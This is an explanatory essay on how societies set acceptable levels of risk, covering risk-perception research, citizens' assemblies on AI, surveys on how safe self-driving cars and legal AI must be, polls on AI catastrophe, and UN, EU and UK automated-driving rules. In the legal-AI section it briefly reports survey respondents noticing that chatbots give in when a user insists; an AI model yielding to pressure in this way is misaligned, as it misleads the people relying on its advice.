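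Inconsistent thresholds lead to avoidable deaths. If one safety rule saves a life for every £10 million and another saves a life for every £500,000, moving £10 million from the first to the second saves 20 people instead of 1. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year with the same money by spending it where it would save the most lives. Social Science Space's *We Need a New Science of Safety* (2016) likewise treats managing risk as a matter of engineering and economics, including whether a precaution is worth its cost.

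Too much caution can also cause deaths by making people poorer. The economics site Econlib quotes Peter Huber as saying that, for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces his risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This doesn't show that money saved on safety would raise his pay.

The argument from consistency is the hardest to answer. Someone who values the lives equally and sees the risks as otherwise alike has no good reason to save 1 person instead of 20. But the argument shows only that similar risks should be treated similarly, not which risks are similar or what level of risk is acceptable.

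### What people mean by "risky"

Paul Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied that second matter in the 1970s by asking groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The League's members also gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year, so a belief that it was killing many people does not explain their ranking. They were worried about a year with a major accident.

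From this and later work, Slovic concluded that experts' ratings follow expected deaths, while lay people also respond to features a death count omits, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether they can control it and whether it threatens future generations. Regulators consider similar features. The EPA surveyed the risks Americans face and found no single level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. The factors it listed, which Fischhoff quotes, include whether the harm is reversible, whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them and what the alternatives are.

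Sunstein replied, in a 2002 review of Slovic's work, that people often disagree with experts simply because they have the facts wrong. That is surely true of some disagreements, and a rough test is whether the correct facts should change the person's mind. The correct crash rate should change the mind of someone who opposes driverless taxis because he believes they crash twice as often as they do, but not of someone who opposes them because nobody consulted cyclists. Experts have a reason to overrule an objection only when it rests on a factual error.

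Even on factual questions, there are limits to how far the public should defer to experts. Experts have made mistakes before, and Hansson points out that the chance that they are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for an outsider. It is not irrational to take that chance into account. Fischhoff adds that experts are poor guides to what the public wants, since they disagree with one another about it and rarely meet the public.

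### Whether agreement is possible

Fischhoff considered the simplest way to find society's threshold, which is to ask everybody, but gave it up because it would take too many long interviews. A person needs a long, careful interview to form an informed view of a single trade-off, pollution may reach everyone on the planet, and there are many technologies to ask about.

Philosophers in the social contract tradition ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this yields an answer, because reasonable people use different rules for choosing under uncertainty. A country might have to choose between two systems. One kills 2 people every year. The other usually kills nobody, but each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000, an average of 1 death a year. Two people with the same information could disagree without either making a mistake, because one goes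 by the average and chooses the second system, while the other goes by the worst case and chooses the first.

Agreeing on a threshold is even harder for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme based on a publicly chosen failure rate. It notes that society has no settled view of how often an AI system may fail in work such as emergency medical triage, so public deliberation would have to create one. Most Americans want AI regulated, but in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) finds little consensus on how to regulate it or whom to trust to do so.

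People who cannot agree on a threshold may still agree on a fair way to choose it. Fischhoff thinks people "quite legitimately" care as much about how officials decide as about what they decide. Officials who forget this can provoke strong resistance. *Risk and Rationality*, a 1991 book by Shrader-Frechette, opens with New Jersey residents who took public officials hostage after being shut out of a decision about a hazardous waste facility, and Illinois townspeople who dug trenches across the access roads to a landfill.

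A fair procedure can still produce an unfair result. For example, a majority could vote, after fair hearings, to put every landfill in the poorest district. This is a reason to combine procedure with a limit on the risk imposed on any individual, as HSE does with its upper bands. Fischhoff would similarly use analysis to decide which side has to make its case. If a technology left some people worse off, its promoters would have to improve the terms for those people or justify an exception. If it passed that test, its opponents would have to explain why it should meet a stricter standard.

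### Procedures in use

At least five kinds of body now help set thresholds, and they differ in who sits on them and what they can decide.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected representatives | Binding limits, bans and liability | Often leaves "acceptable" undefined |
| Standards committee | Mainly technical experts, many from industry | Definitions, test methods and detailed requirements | No public mandate to choose values |
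| Ethics commission | Appointed specialists | Principles, and the order of priority among them | Can only advise |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents chosen by lottery | Values and priorities, after hearing evidence | Usually can only advise, and has little time |
| Court | Judges and the parties to a dispute | What the law requires in a particular case | Depends on somebody suing |

Legislatures have the best claim to speak for the public, but they tend to leave others to work out how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make sure that the remaining risk is "acceptable", but, as van Lier and colleagues note, it does not fully specify how to judge this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations and the EU announced that they would define thresholds for intolerable risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, according to *Intolerable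 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They meant to do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In April 2026, *Bounding the Black Box* found no major jurisdiction that had publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI.

Courts can decide which considerations count. In a case about vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, a US appeals court barred the EPA from considering cost when it set the acceptable level of risk. Meanwhile, a presidential order required cost-benefit analysis of major federal regulations. Fischhoff observes that the court's approach ignored the benefits of cheaper production to society as a whole, while the order ignored which individuals bore the burden of those benefits. The EPA faced conflicting requirements and still had to set the acceptable level of risk itself.

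Ethics commissions and standards committees do different jobs. Germany's commission on automated driving could declare a positive balance of risks necessary, but others had to turn that into law and then into tests. *Bounding the Black Box* would have standards bodies such as ISO handle the tests, translating a failure rate that the public has already agreed on into enforceable requirements. Public agreement should come first, because a committee of engineers given no figure will end up choosing one, if only by deciding how many test kilometres are enough.

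Citizens' assemblies come closest to asking the public directly. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time and expert evidence, and ask for recommendations. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear to pursue its goals, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. In Xiyue's view, they are badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which demands speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within bounds that an assembly had helped to set beforehand. This is close to Lowrance's division of labour, with the judging assigned to an assembly. Habli, who calls the acceptability of risk "a complex social notion not a technical one", would also let trusted representatives of those affected,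 such as regulators, make that judgement.

### Deliberation about AI in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at the invitation of a university research centre. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for all four days. A weighted lottery then picked the 40, to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics. The lottery partly corrected the bias among volunteers. People on the political right made up 11.2% of those who answered, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the assembly.

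The participants chose their own issues and approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. None specified how much harm from AI would be acceptable. The participants' view of AI became more favourable, perhaps because they were better informed. The host may also have influenced them, since it was an AI research centre and one of its professors gave the introductory lecture. However, the participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

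Other exercises have not set a threshold either. A one-day event in Edinburgh in spring 2026 brought together 99 participants, and the resulting report called for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh. Later that year, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens discussed AI as part of a panel on the resilience of democracy, The Brussels Times reported. A North American peace group's inquiry reached consensus after five weeks. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) begins with the water and energy that data centres use, and it is easier to agree on limiting their water use than on a tolerable probability of disaster.

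The most ambitious proposal is for a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) start from the fear among AI companies and governments that anyone who slows down will lose to a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators see inside their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply thresholds the companies define cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. They argue that a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and states could be a witness that all sides can believe.

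Running such an assembly properly would take years. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, written by an advocate of the idea, describes the ideal version as in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly and preferably combined with local referendums. It acknowledges that there may not be enough time for this.

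## What surveys show about the risks people accept

Otway and Cohen (1975) write in *Revealed Preferences* that researchers can learn which risks a society accepts either by surveying people or by analysing recorded statistics.

### Risks people already take

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used statistics to estimate the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as hunting, skiing, smoking and using electric power. He then compared this risk with each activity's yearly benefit in dollars. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity by what the average participant spent on it, and that of an involuntary one by what it contributed to a person's income.

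Starr concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary risks that bring the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

This method has the advantage of looking at real choices, such as a skier's decision to buy a lift pass, rather than answers to a questionnaire, which involve no risk to the person answering. But it assumes that society has already found an essentially optimal balance between the risks and benefits of existing technologies, as *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) points out. That is hard to believe of smoking in the 1940s, when most smokers had never heard that it caused lung cancer, or of a dangerous job in a town with only one employer.

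The factor of 1,000 is also hard to interpret. Skiers choose their risk, but they can also slow down, and they mostly endanger themselves. People who live near a power station differ in all three ways, so the statistics cannot show how much of the gap is due to choice.

Surveys suggest that the public would not accept driverless cars that are only as safe as human drivers. Starr's assumption implies that people would accept them at that level of safety if they bring more benefits than ordinary cars.

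### Thirty activities, judged twice

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues put Starr's question directly to members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in August 2013, with almost the same instructions and 75 people from across the United States, and published the results in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

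In both studies, participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scaling the rest from there. Everyone then decided whether each present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions called a risk acceptable if more safety would not be worth the cost. The researchers used these answers to calculate

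acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor.

In 2013, respondents who rated risks gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable score was 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3.

In half of their judgements, participants in the original study said the activity should be safer, and in only 40% did they say its risk was acceptable. This is a problem for Starr's view that society had got the balance between risks and benefits right, because people who lived with these risks every day did not think so.

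Participants also rated each risk on nine scales, such as how new it was and whether people took it voluntarily. The ratings fell into two groups, "dread" and "unknown". Dread risks were those that people feared on a gut level and that could kill many at once. Unknown risks were new, involuntary, slow to take effect or poorly understood. Later studies added lack of control to the dread group. In 2013, nuclear power scored 5.3 out of 7 on the scale for dread itself, and motor vehicles scored 2.6.

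People ranked the risks in much the same order 35 years later, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. Their views on acceptable risk changed much more. The share of judgements that something should be safer fell from 50% to 26%, perhaps because many of the activities had become safer, or because the League's members were stricter than other Americans. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, and accepted somewhat more risk from activities with larger benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber found neither pattern. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest item, but on average wanted almost no change in that risk.

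Such an average can hide a quarrel. If one person wants handguns to be 10 times safer and another would allow them to be 10 times riskier, the geometric mean that the researchers used is

√(10 × 1/10) = 1,

which looks like satisfaction with the present level. The question that comes first may matter too. People who had just thought about the benefits of motor vehicles wanted them 4.7 times safer, compared with 7.9 times for those who had thought about the risks. Across all 30 items, however, the two groups did not differ significantly, and with so few participants the figures for single items are rough.

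### How much safer a driverless car has to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, found that the 499 people they surveyed in China wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. The researchers worked out that figure from answers to simpler questions.

Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. They randomly gave each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. It listed risks of different sizes, from one death a year for every 1,000 people to one for every 10 million, and the person marked each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a line for each type of car:

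share who accept = a − b × log(frequency of deaths).

Each line shows the frequency that a given share of people, such as half, would accept. Dividing the accepted frequency for human-driven cars by the one for self-driving cars gives how many times safer the self-driving car has to be. For deaths, this figure averaged 4.7 across shares from 30% to 80%.

Liu and colleagues then asked 549 people in South Korea the same questions and got 5.5. The table shows the frequencies that half the respondents would accept, next to the actual death rates.

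| Deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half accept from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because half of the Chinese respondents would accept only about 1/90 of the risk that people in China already run on the roads. For self-driving cars, they would accept only 1/376 of it. Liu and colleagues explain that people have to tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. Starr would have taken the 188 deaths as the accepted level, whereas the level in the survey is 2.1. A regulator can't determine from either figure what level of risk people ought to accept.

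Respondents may also have had little sense of how small these numbers were. The way a rate is written can change how dangerous a risk seems. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

The ratio between the two types of car is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because both groups saw the same small numbers and probably misread them in similar ways. In China, the ratio stayed about the same when the researchers expressed risk as deaths per kilometre driven. It was lower for lesser harms, and for injuries Chinese respondents wanted self-driving cars to be 2.4 times as safe.

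Liu and colleagues tested the result in another way by asking 120 young South Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. The participants rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 10, the same rating an earlier group had given an ordinary taxi. This fits the earlier finding, but the researchers did not try a taxi two or three times as safe, so a smaller margin might have been enough.

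When told that the two taxis were equally safe, students in both countries found the risk of the self-driving one less acceptable. Lower trust, but not fear, statistically accounted for the difference. Some students may have doubted that the car was as safe as they were told. If so, part of the four- or fivefold safety margin people demand allows for error in the risk estimate, and the threshold itself may be closer to the one for human drivers.

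The respondents also did not have to consider the deaths that a strict threshold could cause by delaying deployment. A car four to five times as safe as a human driver causes 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Liu and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by the policy researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are just 10% safer than the average driver could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years, compared with waiting for a much larger improvement. Someone who knew this might accept a car less than four times as safe. But Liu and colleagues warn that crashes by cars only slightly better than people could turn the public against the technology, which would reduce the number of lives saved. They do not offer their figures for immediate use in regulation.

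Neither the Chinese nor the Korean sample was representative, and respondents could not yet try a self-driving car when they answered. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* (2018), Peng Liu called the Chinese result "not conclusive" and hoped to repeat the study in more countries. The Korean study repeated the work, but with the same lead researcher and method. Passengers in several cities now ride in driverless taxis, and their answers could well be different.

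### An AI tool in a tenancy dispute

A ratio such as "four to five times as safe" needs an existing risk to compare with, and many uses of AI have no accident statistics. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, instead asked 488 people in Germany to weigh risks against benefits and explain their reasoning. The survey ran in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

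Respondents read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both use generative AI to learn about their rights. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. On scales of 1 to 5, respondents rated the risks in the story an average of 3.02 for severity and 3.62 for magnitude, meaning the number of people who could be affected. They found the story fairly plausible, at 3.68.

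Respondents also rated how strongly they agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation, which leans slightly towards agreement. The EU's AI Act treats mediation of this kind as high-risk and advice to citizens as a lesser risk, but respondents rated the two almost the same.

People who considered AI systems fair and trustworthy were more likely to think that the benefits of both uses outweighed the risks, and no other factor predicted acceptance of both. Knowledge of AI, frequency of use and opinions about the fairness of German courts had no significant effect. Older people, more right-leaning people and those with a medium level of education were slightly more favourable to AI advice, while highly educated people were more favourable to AI mediation. Together, the factors explained only about 11% of the variation in the answers.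 It is also unclear whether trust in AI leads to acceptance, since people who already like the idea of AI in court may call it fair for that reason.

In their written explanations, respondents worried most about mistakes by the AI, and for mediation the next most common worry was the lack of a human element. Many saw both a benefit and a risk in the same feature. AI advice could help people who cannot afford a lawyer, but it could also favor whoever is better at using the tools. Some thought a machine would be neutral and incorruptible, whereas others had noticed that chatbots tend to give in when a user insists. One respondent saw advantages in "simple cases, such as this rental dispute", and another objected that AI misses the personal circumstances that matter in criminal law.

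Several people made their acceptance depend on a safeguard, such as a lawyer who checks the advice or a judge who makes the final decision. A single rating from 1 to 5 cannot record such a condition, which might matter more to a developer than the rating. Unlike the car surveys, the study shows what people want from the system but gives no threshold, because the researchers did not ask how many wrong answers in a thousand would be too many. People gave the moderate severity rating to a story about a dispute over a flat, and would probably have rated a murder trial differently.

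### Catastrophic risk from advanced AI

Polls about AI disasters usually measure how likely people think a disaster is, not how much risk they would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title overstates this result, since someone can care about extinction and still worry more about paying rent, or may think that no politician can do anything about it.

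Beliefs about AI risk can change within an hour or so. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a talk, and Kestin raised counterarguments in a discussion. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question that did not mention unimpeded development.

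A 2025 survey of 933 Australians came closer to measuring tolerance for risk. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of them expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because people can easily ask for that level of safety when no one mentions the trade-offs.

Noetel argues that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than this standard, citing forecasters who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Noetel seems to be comparing expected deaths. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, roughly the annual toll of the five Dreamliner crashes a day that Noetel asks readers to imagine. But Hansson's objection to averaging a nuclear war with other events applies here too, because an AI catastrophe would probably happen once or never.

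Two other questions in the survey did include a trade-off. In one, 80% of respondents favoured a 10-year delay to advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, though they might still find 0.5% far too high. In the other, half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

That leaves up to half who might accept 1% on those terms, which is a very large risk by ordinary standards. If the catastrophe killed everyone and the 1% were spread evenly over 75 years, each person's risk of death would be

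0.01 ÷ 75 ≈ 1 in 7,500 a year,

which is above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It is also far from the aviation standard that nearly everyone in the same survey had endorsed. A regulator could quote one answer to justify a very strict threshold and the other to justify a lax one. Even a perfectly worded question would leave a difficulty that does not arise with Starr's skiers: the people who refused the 1% risk would have to bear it along with those who accepted it.

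## How laws and regulations state the threshold

An approval authority has to approve or reject a particular vehicle, but the main laws on automated driving give it few numerical criteria for doing so. Most require it to compare the system with a human driver. The European Union has published a figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but only in a footnote, and it lets manufacturers use another measure.

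### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty, which suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Members of the 1998 treaty are expected to start bringing all or part of the global regulation into national law, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the American vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A member that decides it cannot must tell the forum why in writing.

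Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the new rules, including this one, to take effect about a month after the vote.

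Under the draft global regulation, an automated driving system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Neither condition makes the other redundant. A fleet could match careful human drivers on an ordinary day and still pose a danger they don't, because its cars may all run the same software and a bad update could stop thousands of them in the road on the same morning.

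To show that a system meets the conditions, the manufacturer writes a safety case and supports it with simulation, track tests and drives on public roads. It also needs an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures by which the company finds and controls risks from design to scrapping. After launch, it has to monitor the vehicles and report on their performance. The authority can inspect all this and ask for more tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the global regulation. According to Sidley, the safety case has to demonstrate that the system is free from unreasonable risk and that any residual risk is below an "unreasonable risk", a summary that gives no threshold beyond the phrase itself.

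The rules contain no maximum crash rate. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The meeting records are in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules. This approach is reasonable because Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, and a crash rate that suits a slow shuttle may make no sense for a lorry on a motorway. Developers can also tune a system to pass a fixed set of tests without making it much safer outside those tests.

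Two authorities can read the same words and accept different amounts of risk. Under the 1958 treaty, the other members would then have to recognise both approvals, so the most lenient authority could end up setting the threshold for everyone. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements on the competence of authorities would also apply to countries that recognise another country's approval. The UK's representative answered that they would apply only to the country that grants it.

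### The competent and careful driver

British courts have long judged drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person whose driving falls below what would be expected of such a driver commits careless driving. A court applies the test to one person's driving on one occasion, and it can decide that reading a newspaper at the wheel was careless without crash statistics.

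Applied to an automated driving system, the phrase could refer to results or conduct. It could require the system to crash no more often than competent and careful drivers do, or to do what such a driver would do in each situation. A driverless taxi might have half the crash rate of careful drivers but sometimes pass a stopped school bus while children are getting off. It would meet the first requirement but not the second, even if it had never hit a child.

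To address this, the UK proposed on 31 May 2026 that the guidance accompanying the UN rules should have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the driver comparison, taking national differences into account (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver, such as a model of human reactions or data on real drivers, or judge the system's behaviour directly. A revised version, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under the same title, calls the careful driver a "general concept" and presumes no approach to be better than another. It also warns that data on human drivers need to be selected, processed and interpreted appropriately.

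A manufacturer that picks the data set on human drivers chooses much of its own threshold, although it has to explain the choice to an authority that can refuse it. In an invented example, all the drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million kilometres. Leaving out those who were drunk or speeding lowers the rate to 2.5, and leaving out newly qualified drivers as well lowers it to 2. A system with a rate of 2.2 is then safer than a careful driver if newly qualified drivers are included, but more dangerous if they are left out.

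In May 2026, SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, raised the separate question of which faults in vehicles already in service amount to an unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed that a performance problem should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk within the system's declared operational design domain. The factors listed in the draft guidance would inform that decision but would not settle it by themselves.

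SAE has a point, since an authority that treated every late lane change as an unreasonable risk would soon receive more reports than it could handle. But the wording is partly circular. Manufacturers are to consider how often a problem occurs and how much harm it does, but the wording doesn't define how often is too often. The restriction to the declared domain also requires interpretation. If a car declared only for dry weather fails to detect rain and keeps driving, somebody will have to decide whether that is a fault inside the domain or outside it.

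The guidance is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum's working party on automated vehicles asked in September 2026 for a revised text to go to the forum in November, with possible adoption in March 2027. Even if adopted, the guidance will only explain the rules. The May draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds no obligations, so a manufacturer could depart from it and still comply.

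The rules themselves also need amending. In a paper for an October meeting, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack matching instructions for assessors, as well as instructions not tied to any requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). At the same meeting, Japan raised a concern about systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, because investigators may be unable to work out why such a system crashed. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

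### The figure in the European footnote

The EU has had detailed rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they define "unreasonable risk" differently from ISO 26262. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This comparison replaces the reference to society's moral concepts in ISO 26262. It is in substance the French railway rule GAMAB, which is less strict than the positive risk balance that the German ethics commission wanted.

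The definition doesn't specify who is driving the manual vehicle, which suggests the average driver. But an annex directs manufacturers to take account of data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" when they define their acceptance criteria, along with accident data and the state of the art. The regulation therefore suggests two human benchmarks, the average driver and a competent, careful driver who is considerably safer.

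The number is in a footnote to that annex. Based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU, the Commission suggests that manufacturers could consider a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, this is

10⁻⁷ deaths per hour ÷ 50 km per hour = 2 deaths per billion km.

Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) puts US road deaths at about 36,700 a year. Americans drive roughly 5.3 trillion kilometres a year, so the rate is about 7 deaths per billion kilometres. A vehicle at the European limit would be about three and a half times as safe as the American average, not far from what people in China and South Korea asked for in Liu and colleagues' surveys. In Great Britain the rate is only about 3, so the same vehicle would be one and a half times as safe as the average there.

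Because the limit is set per hour, it allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre, although they ought to kill fewer people. At 25 kilometres an hour, a plausible average for a city shuttle, it allows 4 deaths per billion kilometres, which is higher than the rate for British roads as a whole. At 100 kilometres an hour, it allows 1 death per billion kilometres.

For one passenger the figure looks like this. Someone who spends 500 hours a year alone in such vehicles, and who would be the victim of every fatal crash, runs a yearly risk of

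500 × 10⁻⁷ = 1 in 20,000.

That is half HSE's upper limit for members of the public, but five times what Germany's MEM rule would allow. The assumption is deliberately harsh, since some of the people killed would be pedestrians or occupants of other cars.

All of this is only indicative. The footnote lets a manufacturer use other metrics and methods if it can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The figure is still useful, because a company that proposes something much laxer will have to explain why.

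The regulation is firmer about what a vehicle must do in particular situations. It must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres an hour, as long as the vehicle is travelling at no more than 60. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the vehicle has only to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 kilometres an hour. When another car cuts in, the vehicle has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

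v ÷ 2β + ρ + τ ÷ 2,

where v is the closing speed, β the strongest braking assumed, ρ the delay before the vehicle begins to brake and τ the time its brakes take to reach full force. With belted passengers the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. For a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour, or 16.7 metres per second, the result is

16.7 ÷ 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 ≈ 1.64 seconds.

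The law here requires more than human performance, since no human driver can start to brake a tenth of a second after a car swerves in. But the vehicle need not avoid a collision if the other car leaves only 1.5 seconds before impact, or was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before it cut in. For a shuttle with standing passengers, who would fall over if it braked hard, the regulation assumes much gentler braking, and the required time rises to 3.63 seconds. A collision after a cut-in that leaves 2 seconds may therefore be permissible for a shuttle but not for a car. The assumed braking rate reflects a trade-off between injuries to the shuttle's passengers and danger to the people in the other vehicle.

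These are limits on behaviour, and converting them into an expected number of deaths requires knowing how often cars cut in. Manufacturers may depart from the limits if they document their own safety measures and assumptions and support these with data from vehicles in service.

Once the approval authority is satisfied with the documents, the audit and the tests, the residual risk is "deemed to be acceptable" for the vehicle's entry into service. This is a judgment, since the authority has checked the manufacturer's argument and made spot checks but has not measured the risk. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

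The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of March 2026, did not change the footnote but set a much stricter rule for automated parking. A car that parks itself must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path in the direction of driving, and its top speed must be 30 kilometres an hour or less. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for the tests. In return, the Commission began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, starting with these cars. A rule of no collisions is practical in a car park because a slow car can nearly always stop and waiting another minute matters very little to the driver, but the same rule would keep an automated taxi off the road.

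### Britain's two conditions

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel "safely", which the Act vaguely defines as travelling to an acceptably safe standard. To make that standard more specific, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles after consulting businesses, road users and road safety groups. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them.

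A system can meet one condition and fail another. Suppose driverless taxis are exactly as safe per kilometre as careful drivers, but so cheap that people take them instead of the train. Each taxi meets the driver test, but road deaths rise because there is more traffic, which violates only the condition about the roads as a whole. A manufacturer can do little about this, since the number of journeys depends on fares, rival companies and government policy on trains.

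The driver condition is stricter than the EU's definition if "manually driven" means driven by an average person. If the rate is 3 deaths per billion kilometres for average drivers and, say, 2 for careful ones, a vehicle with a rate of 2.5 would meet the EU definition but not the British condition. The Act contains no such figures. It sets an aim for ministers and leaves them to decide how to measure the careful driver, which the UN guidance has not settled either.

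### The American search for an objective standard

American vehicle law has used the phrase "unreasonable risk" since the 1960s, to define motor vehicle safety and as a ground for recalls, but Congress has never defined it with a number. By contrast, the law requires a federal vehicle safety standard to meet the need for safety, be practicable and be "stated in objective terms", so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and know whether it complies. A requirement to drive like a careful person would probably not be objective enough.

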